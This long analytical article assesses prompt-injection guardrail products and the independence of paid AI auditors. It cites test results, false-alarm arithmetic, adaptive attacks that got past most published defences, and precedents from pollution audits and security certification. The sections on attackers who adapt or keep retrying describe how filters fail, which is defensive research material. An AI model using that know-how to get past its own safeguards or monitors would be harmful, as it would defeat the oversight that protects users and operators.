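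The researchers assembled 379 attack prompts and 121 harmless ones for four imaginary applications, including a banking assistant and a French translator. Each product classified every prompt as an attack or harmless, first from the prompt alone and then with the application's system prompt attached.

| Product | Attacks caught, prompt alone | False alarms, prompt alone | Attacks caught, with system prompt | False alarms, with system prompt |
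|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuff | 84.0% | 68.0% | Timed out | Timed out |
| LLM Guard | 60.4% | 12.3% | 56.2% | 36.3% |
| Vigil | 51.6% | 9.0% | 41.6% | 4.1% |
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% | 5.7% | 70.9% | 14.0% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36.4% | 6.6% | 48.0% | 7.4% |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30.0% | 8.2% | 31.9% | 9.9% |
| LangKit (similarity scanner) | 21.8% | 9.9% | 45.3% | 14.8% |
| LangKit (canary scanner) | 13.0% | 0% | 13.9% | 0% |

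Palit and Woods judged Lakera Guard and LLM Guard the best overall. Rebuff caught the most attacks, but it also flagged two thirds of the harmless prompts and took 29 seconds per prompt, compared with less than a tenth of a second for Lakera Guard.

Lakera's false alarm rate of 14 per cent is roughly a hundred times what the company later advertised. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers wrote 30 of the harmless prompts to resemble attacks. On a public dataset with simpler attacks, Lakera's rate was 0.7 per cent. The test was also too small to check the advertised figure, because a product that raises no false alarms on 121 harmless prompts could still have a true rate of about 2.5 per cent. Showing with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

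The choice of attacks mattered just as much. With the system prompt attached, Lakera Guard stopped every attack generated by Nvidia's Garak scanner but let through 83 per cent of those from another free tool, so a vendor that tested only with Garak could have advertised a perfect score.

An accuracy figure can be useless even when it is calculated correctly. In this test, 75.8 per cent of the prompts were attacks, so a filter that flagged every prompt would have been 75.8 per cent accurate, better than any of the seven products in either round. The researchers' baseline, an old ChatGPT model that they asked to classify the prompts, came close to flagging everything. With the system prompts attached, it flagged 86 per cent of the harmless prompts and was still 78.4 per cent accurate.

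F5 bought Calypso's maker in 2025, so the F5 product that scored 98.36 per cent in SecureIQLab's test may be partly based on Calypso, which caught about 32 per cent of attacks in the Edinburgh test. The technology may have improved enormously, or SecureIQLab's attacks may have been easier to spot. Finding out would require running both sets of attacks against both versions.

### A million messages and 10,098 alerts

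Most of the Edinburgh prompts were attacks, but nearly all messages in real traffic are harmless, so the false alarm rate matters much more in practice than it appears to in the test.

Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages, and that one message in 10,000 is an attack. A million messages then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless messages. The filter catches 99 of the attacks and flags 9,999 of the harmless messages, so security staff have to look at 101 false alarms for every attack they find.

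Catching the hundredth attack would hardly change a security team's workload. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would leave about ten false alarms for each real attack, which a team might manage.

Many guardrails fall further short of that than the example does. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models. One of them, PolyGuard-8B, had low error rates of both kinds when judging prompts, missing 9.58 per cent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagging 9.11 per cent of the safe ones. At those rates, the same million messages would produce about 91,000 alerts, of which 90 would be real.

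Many filters block what they flag without human review, so a false alarm leaves a customer without an answer. For an agent, the risk of a false alarm grows with each document it reads during a task. If a filter has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each document, an agent that reads 20 documents has an 18 per cent chance of at least one interruption.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured false alarms by replaying 97 simulated tasks in which nothing malicious occurred. A detector from Protect AI flagged 30 per cent of the harmless data that the tools returned, which would have stopped 69 per cent of the tasks. Another, PIGuard, flagged a message saying only that the user's password had been updated. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost nothing, so frequent false alarms aren't inevitable.

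### An attacker with 300 attempts

The other half of the headline figure, the share of attacks caught, is misleading if an attacker can keep trying. If a filter has a 99 per cent chance of blocking each attempt, its chance of blocking 300 independent attempts in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The attacker therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Small differences between high block rates matter a lot. F5 reports that AI Guardrails blocked 99.33 per cent of prompt injections in one SecureIQLab test and, combined with F5's web firewall, 95 per cent in another. An attacker would need about 100 independent attempts for an even chance of success at the higher rate, but only 14 at the lower rate.

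Real attempts are not independent. Someone who sends the same blocked message 300 times will probably fail every time, while someone who learns from each refusal should succeed more often than calculated. The defender can also respond, because hundreds of attempts set off hundreds of alerts, and a burst from one account is easier to notice than scattered false alarms. If the company suspends an account after ten blocked messages, an attacker's chance of success with each account falls below 10 per cent, although they may have several accounts.

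### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attackers who adapted to each defence. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. The research team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

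For example, attacks from a fixed list had succeeded 2 per cent of the time against a defence called MetaSecAlign, and the adapted attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Four of the 12 defences were guardrails, and the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against those from Protect AI, Meta and Google, and 71 per cent against PIGuard.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of cases, one automated attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants together broke every case. A vendor that tests its product only with automated tools may therefore miss weaknesses that a determined person would find.

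Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much it would cost, so their results don't mean that nine in ten everyday attacks get past a filter. They accept that filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers. That may be enough for a shop whose chatbot attracts pranksters, but it isn't enough for a bank that expects organised criminals.

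Some of the researchers had a stake in the outcome. Schulhoff, who helped run the human competition, sells AI security training. But other members of the team ran the automated attacks, which support the same conclusion, and Google DeepMind staff co-authored a paper in which Google's own filter, Model Armor, did badly.

According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a separate team had already tested eight defences against prompt injection with adaptive attacks, and more than half of the attacks succeeded against each one.

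### The retests of 2026

Later tests mostly support the warning about fixed lists of attacks, though they differ too much from that experiment to count as exact replications. Liu compared 15 detectors that anyone can download on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and τ-bench imitate the records an agent reads while working in an office or serving customers, and BIPIA hides attacks in emails, tables and answers about code. The table gives the share of attacks that five of the detectors caught when Liu set each to flag 1 per cent of harmless inputs.

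| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

A buyer who looked only at BIPIA would choose PIGuard, which caught almost nothing on AgentDojo. Liu found a likely reason for the difference. PIGuard's published training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, which were very similar to the test attacks but did not include them. Horizon-Labs, trained on data that resembled an agent's normal inputs, came first on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between that data and the benchmarks' attacks.

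Commercial vendors rarely publish their training data, so customers can't check for this problem. They can test a filter on their own agent's data, as Liu recommends. All of Liu's attacks came from fixed lists, so an attacker who adapted to these detectors would probably get past them more often.

*BELLS-O* (2026) shows again that a detection rate alone is not enough to judge a product. On two types of jailbreak, Lakera Guard caught 92 per cent of the attacks and LLM Guard 52 per cent, while PIGuard and Meta's Prompt Guard models caught less than 7 per cent. But Lakera Guard and LLM Guard flagged between 41 and 64 per cent of the harmless prompts of the same types.

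The length of a test can also affect its result. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) used an automated attacker to try to extract three secrets from a chatbot. After 250 attacks, every defence they tested had still prevented a complete leak. Within 3,000 attacks, the attacker had got past every individual defence that relied on an AI model's judgement. An input filter that combined fixed rules with an AI classifier failed first, after about 390 attacks.

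### Who pays the new testing labs

Buyers can read academic tests at little cost, but the results soon go out of date, and few academics can get access to every commercial product. Two testing companies have offered to provide the missing tests.

In March 2026, SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* set out a plan to compare AI firewalls, another name for guardrails that sit between a model and its users. The lab considered 18 products, including ones from Google, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and F5. It planned to measure false alarms as well as attacks caught, and to pay for the test with its own money. Testing was due to start in May, and the results were due on 20 July, shortly before the Black Hat security conference. By early December, SecureIQLab did not appear to have published them.

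The plan discloses that vendors can pay the lab for the right to use their results in marketing. A vendor with a very poor score is unlikely to do so. SecureIQLab's *Bridging the Security Intelligence Gap* explains that the lab also awards badges in four categories, Leader, Contender, Visionary and Upcomer. None of these names suggests a poor result.

Vendors have two weeks to dispute their scores and can get a retest if they show that the lab configured their product wrongly. This is reasonable as long as every vendor has the same chance. Vendors can withdraw only on limited grounds, but one is SecureIQLab's own judgement that publication would not serve the public interest. A product withdrawn after testing would be listed as "Tested, not published", so buyers would at least know that a result exists.

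A product gets full credit for blocking and logging an attack, 75 per cent for blocking it without a log, and 25 per cent for logging an attack that it lets through. A security score of 75 could therefore mean that a product blocks every attack but logs none, or that it blocks and logs three quarters of attacks and misses the rest completely.

SecureIQLab does publish bad scores. In March, it reported that 12 cloud firewalls, which are conventional network products, scored between 36.3 and 98.5 per cent for security (SecureIQLab, 2026). But buyers are more likely to see the good scores. Harness, for example, advertises its score of 99.8 per cent in the lab's test of web application protection, and F5 advertises its place in the top tier of the same test.

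F5's score of 98.36 per cent was published before the comparison of AI firewalls began, so it comes from a separate test. F5's announcement does not include that test's false alarm rate or the name of whoever paid for it. SecureIQLab has measured false alarms before, in a test of web application products where it sent each product 1,269 harmless requests and 1,334 attacks. IT Brief New Zealand reported that vendors did not pay to take part in that earlier test. A buyer could ask F5 for the guardrail test's false alarm rate and who paid for it.

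The other company, NSS Labs, published a white paper in March on how to test guardrails, with support from F5, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails. Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, quotes an F5 employee describing F5's contribution as decades of expertise. F5 does have that expertise, but it has helped to design a test that may be used on its own product.

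NSS Labs (2026) released its full test method in April, with Keysight, a maker of test equipment, as lead partner. Vendors can't see all the test cases in advance, which should make it harder to train a filter just to pass the tests. The lab tests each product against the features its vendor has publicly documented, and doesn't plan to name a single winner. This is a good way to check whether a product does what its vendor claims, but a worse way to compare products, because a product whose vendor claims fewer features is tested on fewer features. NSS Labs does not appear to have published any guardrail results from the method yet.

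Some companies that sell security also rate products. In June, Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) ranked more than 100 AI agents in what the company called the first independent rating of its kind. Adversa made the method open source, which lets others check the scores.

### What antivirus testing offers as a precedent

Labs have tested antivirus software for decades and have faced the same problem of vendors paying for access to favorable results. The industry responded by forming the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and test labs.

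SecureIQLab designed its AI firewall test to comply with AMTSO's standard, which required it to promise to announce the test publicly, treat all products equally, and disclose its funding and any material conflicts of interest. The standard lets a lab charge vendors for taking part. These promises make it easier to see who might have influenced a result, but a lab can keep all of them and still use attacks that any filter would catch.

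Having vendors in the organisation has also led to a lawsuit. In 2018 the original NSS Labs, which closed two years later, sued AMTSO and three security vendors, accusing them of conspiring to restrict independent testing. The case ended without a ruling on the accusation.

Antivirus labs count both the attacks a product misses and the legitimate activity it wrongly blocks. WatchGuard's *Strong Q4 SE Labs EPS Results Demonstrating Effective Protection & Low Friction* advertises an AAA grade, the highest available, from SE Labs, which tests for both. Guardrail vendors could already report both figures.

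Public testing can also improve products for customers who never read the results. NSS Labs' *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products* describes flaws its tests exposed in firewalls from Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet. Both companies quickly issued fixes.

The antivirus precedent has limits. An antivirus lab can collect malicious files that criminals are using that week, whereas Palit and Woods admit that their prompts came from researchers' ideas and may not resemble real attacks. Attacks on AI systems are also harder to define. "Delete this file" is an ordinary request when it comes from the file's owner, but an attack when it is hidden in a stranger's email. A guardrail test therefore has to reproduce the setting as well as the message, and its results may not apply to a customer with a different setting.

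### One layer among several

Vendors can reply that judging a filter alone is unfair because it is meant to be one layer among several. NSS Labs takes this view, and its method is supposed to show buyers which products complement each other. Critics partly agree. Liu recommends combining detectors with defences that limit what an agent can do, and Nasr and colleagues regard filters as a useful but limited component.

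A second filter helps only if it stops attacks that the first one misses. If the first filter misses 10 per cent of attacks and the second misses 10 per cent of those, only 1 per cent get through. If both miss the same attacks, 10 per cent still get through and the customer has paid for a second filter that adds no protection. Nasr and colleagues found that adding more filters did not solve the problem, because their attacks also got past combinations of filters.

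The most useful number would be the share of the first layer's misses that the second layer catches. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which tests a filter that checks both prompts and responses, allows a rough estimate. With one language model, checking prompts caught 93.1 per cent of attacks, and checking responses as well raised the total to 93.9 per cent, so the second check caught only about 12 per cent of what the first had missed. An equally good second check that failed independently of the first would have raised the total to about 99.5 per cent. However, some of the missed prompts may not have produced a harmful response for the second check to catch.

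Deep and colleagues report results more favourable to vendors. When they combined several defences that had each failed alone, only 23 of 5,000 attacks made the chatbot leak anything, and none of those revealed a secret. Adding a simple program that blocked any response containing text from the system prompt cut the leaks to zero.

That zero is weak evidence because the program and the researchers' scoring both checked only for exact copies of the protected text, so a leak in any other form would have counted as a success for the defence. Most of the team worked for Swept AI, and the paper recommends verifying such defences with tools like Swept AI's. The improvement from combining the weaker defences doesn't depend on that program, but it comes from one experiment with one model.

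To support layered defences, F5 reports that adding AI Guardrails to its web firewall raised protection against attacks on language models from 19 to 97 per cent. This shows that the guardrail stops attacks the firewall misses, as expected, since web firewalls mostly look for malicious web traffic. A customer who has already restricted an agent's permissions needs to know how much protection the guardrail adds to those restrictions.

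A lab could test whether a filter adds protection beyond tight permissions by giving the same persistent attackers four versions of one agent: one with no added protection, one with a filter, one with tight permissions, and one with both. It would count the harmful actions the attackers completed and the legitimate tasks that failed. If attackers completed 20 thefts against tight permissions alone and five once the filter was added, the result would support the vendors' case for the filter. If the filter left the number of thefts unchanged and stopped a tenth of the legitimate tasks, the customer would do better to spend the money elsewhere.

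## Can an auditor paid by the company be independent?

Someone would have to pay for such a test, and the vendor is usually the most willing. Most checks on AI security practice raise the same difficulty, because the company under examination usually chooses and pays its examiner. This is true when companies regulate themselves and hire reviewers to back up their promises, when buyers and insurers ask vendors for certificates, and when governments adopt a standard but mostly leave outside firms to judge who conforms.

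*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The scale runs from a company's own staff up to an outsider who has enforceable rights of access and is appointed and paid by someone other than the company. Most third-party audits of algorithms fall in between, because the auditor is a separate organisation but the audited company pays it.

### How a fee can bend a report

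Suppose an auditor earns $400,000 a year from an AI developer and expects to keep the account for another four years. A damning report would probably cost it that $1.6 million. A lenient report would cost it nothing unless somebody discovered what it left out. If exposure has a 5 per cent chance and would cost the auditor $10 million in lost business, the expected loss from leniency is only $500,000. The chance of exposure would have to rise above 16 per cent for an honest report to be the better financial choice.

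These numbers are invented, but they illustrate two ways to change the auditor's decision. Somebody can recheck enough audits that a dishonest one is likely to be exposed, or take away the client's power to end the contract, so that the auditor loses no money by reporting honestly.

An auditor can also help a client without hiding anything, because the two agree on the audit's scope before work starts. A developer might propose an audit that covers its public chatbot but not its research prototypes, and the auditor could then truthfully report that the chatbot's controls work. The Hugging Face break-in came mainly from an OpenAI research prototype, so an honest audit of the company's products could have missed the danger.

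Many audit firms also sell advice. If a firm audits access controls it designed for a developer and reports that they don't work, it is criticizing its own design and may endanger a consulting contract worth more than the audit.

Competition then spreads leniency from one audit firm to the rest. A developer that asks three firms for quotes can learn which is easiest to satisfy, and the strict firms lose business until they relax their standards. Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation* gives the example of British school-leaving exams, which several companies sell. Schools choose the exams they think are easiest, and by 2007 the head of one exam company admitted that declining standards were a problem.

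An auditor that refuses the company's money is still under some pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators need developers' permission to examine future models, so even a non-profit that charges nothing may hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding.

The best defence of paid auditors is that nobody will pay for an audit that people don't believe, so a firm that wants to stay in business for the long term has a reason to be strict. Other industries offer some evidence on whether that reason is strong enough.

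### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules already included several of the usual safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

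Audit prices were so low that many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, and plants that disclosed a payment paid 24,000 on average. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. They put about half, chosen at random, under a new arrangement:

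- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

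Under the old arrangement, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 per cent less likely to do this. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both arrangements at the same time. When the researchers compared each of these firms with itself, they found that it reported more truthfully when it had less to gain from pleasing the client. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The result also suggests that auditors' bias can be corrected, although Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply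 involved in a client's interests.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A well-paid auditor whose work nobody rechecks can keep the fee and also take a bribe. Even with rechecks, an auditor who still needs plants to hire them gains from a reputation for leniency.

The method would also be harder to apply to AI. A second team can remeasure a chimney ten days later and expect a similar number, but an AI developer may have changed its model by then, and two competent teams can disagree about whether its staff would notice an intruder.

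### Seals on untrustworthy websites

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified their privacy practices for a fee. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether such seals identified trustworthy sites, using data that the company SiteAdvisor had collected on about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked for spyware.

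| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among them | Untrustworthy sites among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. About 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing it.

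TRUSTe relied heavily on what applicants said about themselves. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything. TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every successful applicant first had to make changes. Even if both claims are true, a certifier that rejects one applicant in eight can still attract an unusually bad group. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor marked sites down for practices that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending hundreds of emails. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

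BBBOnLine is evidence that a certifier can be strict even when the sites it certifies pay it. It too charged them, up to $7,000 a year, but it examined applicants more thoroughly and seems to have done better, although three bad sites out of 287 are too few to be sure. It later closed the privacy programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

The history of TRUSTe also weakens the argument from reputation. SiteAdvisor's later tests found none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 sites certified in January 2006 failed. Respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and less respectable sites could then pay to benefit from it.

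### The Common Criteria and the smallest possible claim

The Common Criteria, the main international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, is closer to AI security. A vendor seeking a certificate writes a "security target", which states what the product protects and which parts a laboratory will examine. The vendor then chooses and pays a licensed laboratory to test the product against that document. A national authority reviews the work, and more than 30 countries recognise the result. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022) gives an average cost of about $250,000.

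Patel (2026), a former evaluator at one of these laboratories, explains in *SoK* how the scope of an evaluation can shrink. The vendor's consultant may look for the smallest claim that a laboratory can evaluate. For example, the security target can state that the customer's own directory handles logins, which makes secure login an assumption that nobody tests. Each exclusion may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little to examine. The certificate then covers one version of the product in one configuration, which customers may never use.

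As a result, Anderson and Fuloria report, Microsoft got Windows NT evaluated for workstations without disks, a set-up that few customers wanted. They also describe a French proposal for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours at the wheel. The British government thought the design was insecure, but an English laboratory had evaluated it, and the government gave way to avoid undermining confidence in its own laboratories. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, however many flaws came to light in products it had evaluated.

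In another case, banks advertised card readers as "Common Criteria Evaluated". The readers were required to make tampering cost a criminal at least $25,000, but researchers found the two most common models trivial to hack and defeated one with a paperclip. A laboratory had evaluated the readers, but no national authority had certified them, and the banks' trade association kept the report and the laboratory's name confidential.

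This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment. The cases were chosen because something went wrong, and nobody compared these products with similar ones whose evaluators had been paid by someone else. Patel makes no claim about how common the failures are. The American scheme has not changed who pays, but it now holds every product in a category to the same published list of requirements, so a vendor has much less freedom to choose an easy target.

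### Auditors ask for rules

The six companies that signed the White House Accord have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for those auditors to finish. The Accord doesn't define independence or specify what qualifications an auditor needs.

Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, calls this a critical gap and warns that two developers could both keep the promise with audits of vastly different rigour (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that left out major risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent review of auditors' work.

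Patrick Sullivan, an executive at the audit firm A-LIGN, also wants rules for auditors. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), he argues that a credible market would protect the public and shield careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

Both firms sell such audits, and strict qualifications would keep out some of their rivals. But Sullivan's point about undercutting matches what happened in Gujarat, where the going price was too low for honest work. And some of Desai's proposals would add to Schellman's own obligations. The proposals would still leave the developer free to choose and pay its auditor.

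Accountants have started to combine their methods with technical tests. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC offer a SOC 2 examination together with certification to AIUC-1, the standard AIUC uses for its insurance. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm checks the controls with which a company protects its customers' data. AIUC-1 adds quarterly tests of the AI agent itself. The combination should catch more than either part alone, since a company can keep good access records and still have an agent that follows instructions in strangers' emails. The vendor still pays, though. Desai welcomes the offering but cautions that better methods can't guarantee credible results.

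It isn't clear that there are enough auditors to meet new demand. An Illinois AI safety law requires an audit, but Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". Auditing research is also at an early stage. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that over half of the documents it covered did not identify the auditor, and about two thirds only proposed or outlined an audit.

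### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for such a profession. They want auditors to examine whole companies, including models they never release, and to state on a four-level scale how much confidence a reader can place in the result. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can still miss | Who audits and pays | Rough cost |
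|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | One small team that discloses its conflicts | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; several systems, samples of training logs, past incidents, interviews with staff | Problems in anything not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Accredited auditors with several sources of income | $1 million or more |
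| 3, high | Years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

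They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. Level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only with large investments.

The labels would help buyers, because someone who sees "limited assurance" beside "We found no evidence in three weeks of testing" is less likely to mistake that modest claim for a guarantee. But the plan bars the company from paying the auditor only at the third level and above, not at the first two, which are all that most developers could get for now. At those two levels, an auditor who depends on the company for payment would be doing the kind of audit least able to detect deception.

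There are so few frontier developers that auditors would find it hard to avoid depending on individual clients. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. A firm that audited all six signatories of the Accord for equal fees, and had no other work, would get almost 17 per cent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors who also do other kinds of work.

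Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would benefit from a larger audit market, including METR, Apollo Research, AIUC and UL Solutions. But they also propose a body that would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one Congress created for financial auditors after Enron collapsed. They asked for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to stop auditors depending on the companies they audit. Six companies are instead spending that December choosing their own auditors.

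An auditor who uses an AI model to inspect a system that runs on the same model can lack independence no matter who pays, because the auditor and the system may overlook the same faults. If each misses 10 per cent of faults, 1 per cent will escape both when their misses are independent, but 5.5 per cent will when the misses have a correlation of 0.5. Using a different model for the audit might reduce this overlap.

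### Should evaluators need a licence?

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators of AI models would not need a licence. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the bill's wording on overriding state laws, which is a separate issue from licensing evaluators.

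The case for licences is that a developer could otherwise satisfy the law by hiring a friendly start-up with no reputation to lose. If evaluators need a licence, a regulator can revoke it.

The main argument against licensing auditors is that evaluators are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. A demanding licence could exclude academics and small non-profits, and leave the work to large audit firms that are good at paperwork but know less about models. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting lead auditors and letting unaccredited specialists do limited parts of the work.

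Both sides may expect too much from licensing auditors. Gujarat certified its auditors, yet auditors there still falsified readings. The Common Criteria authorities license their laboratories, but no laboratory seems to have feared losing its licence. An unlicensed evaluator whose work somebody rechecks may be more reliable than a licensed one whom nobody inspects. For any bill, who would do the rechecking matters more than whether evaluators are licensed.

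### What the remedies cost and what they fix

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Bribes and careless work | Companies lose their choice of specialist |
| Pooled fees | The client's hold over payment; fees too low for honest work | The client's choice of auditor | A levy to pay for the audits |
| Accreditation | Incompetence | Pressure from the client | Paperwork, and fewer new auditors |
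| Rotation | Long, comfortable relationships | The next client may want leniency too | Each new auditor has to learn the systems |
| Liability | Indifference to mistakes | Harm far larger than the auditor's assets | Higher fees; refusals to audit risky systems |
| Public evaluators | Dependence on fees | Dependence on politics and, without legal powers, on developers' consent | Salaries from public funds |

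Random assignment, pooled fees and rechecks work best together, and they need not be expensive. If each of the Accord's six signatories had a $1 million level 2 audit each year, and a second team repeated a fifth of the work at the same rate, the total cost would be $7.2 million a year, which is small for companies of their size.

Finding a body that can make companies accept an assigned auditor is harder than funding the audits. A plant in Gujarat that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, so it had a strong reason to accept whichever auditor it was assigned. An industry alliance could run a similar pool, but a developer that disliked its auditor could leave the alliance. An insurer could appoint the auditor as a condition of cover. Brundage and colleagues favour research into this idea because an insurer loses money when an assessment is wrong, although,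 as with AIUC, that depends on how much of the loss the insurer bears.

Rotation looks less promising. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports, presumably because the next plant's owners wanted a good report as much as the last plant's did. Rotation also creates a security risk specific to this field, since every new firm with deep access to a developer's systems gives thieves another way in.

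Liability has more to recommend it, but the law can expose auditors to too much risk or give developers too much protection. Edelman suggested making certifiers pay for their worst mistakes, at a time when TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its certificates at all. Brundage and colleagues worry that an AI auditor could face claims far larger than its fee and would therefore refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, which most need it. They propose protecting auditors who follow good practice, as long as victims can still sue someone. A lenient auditor also becomes more valuable to a developer if a favourable audit counts in court as evidence of reasonable care, as it would under the Ohio bill. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

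Public evaluators don't take fees from the companies they evaluate. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, whereas METR has between 21 and 50 employees. The institute's American counterpart has far fewer resources. But public evaluation can be slow. Before the Common Criteria, NSA engineers evaluated computer systems for the American government. Each evaluation often took two or three years, so certified products were always well behind the market. An AI model would be obsolete before such an evaluation ended.

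A public institute could avoid much of that delay by leaving the full audits to private firms and repeating a random fifth of their work. The engineering colleges did these repeat audits in Gujarat, and they could be impartial because the rules barred them from auditing those plants themselves. The institute would need the same access as the original auditors, guaranteed by law if developers could otherwise refuse it.
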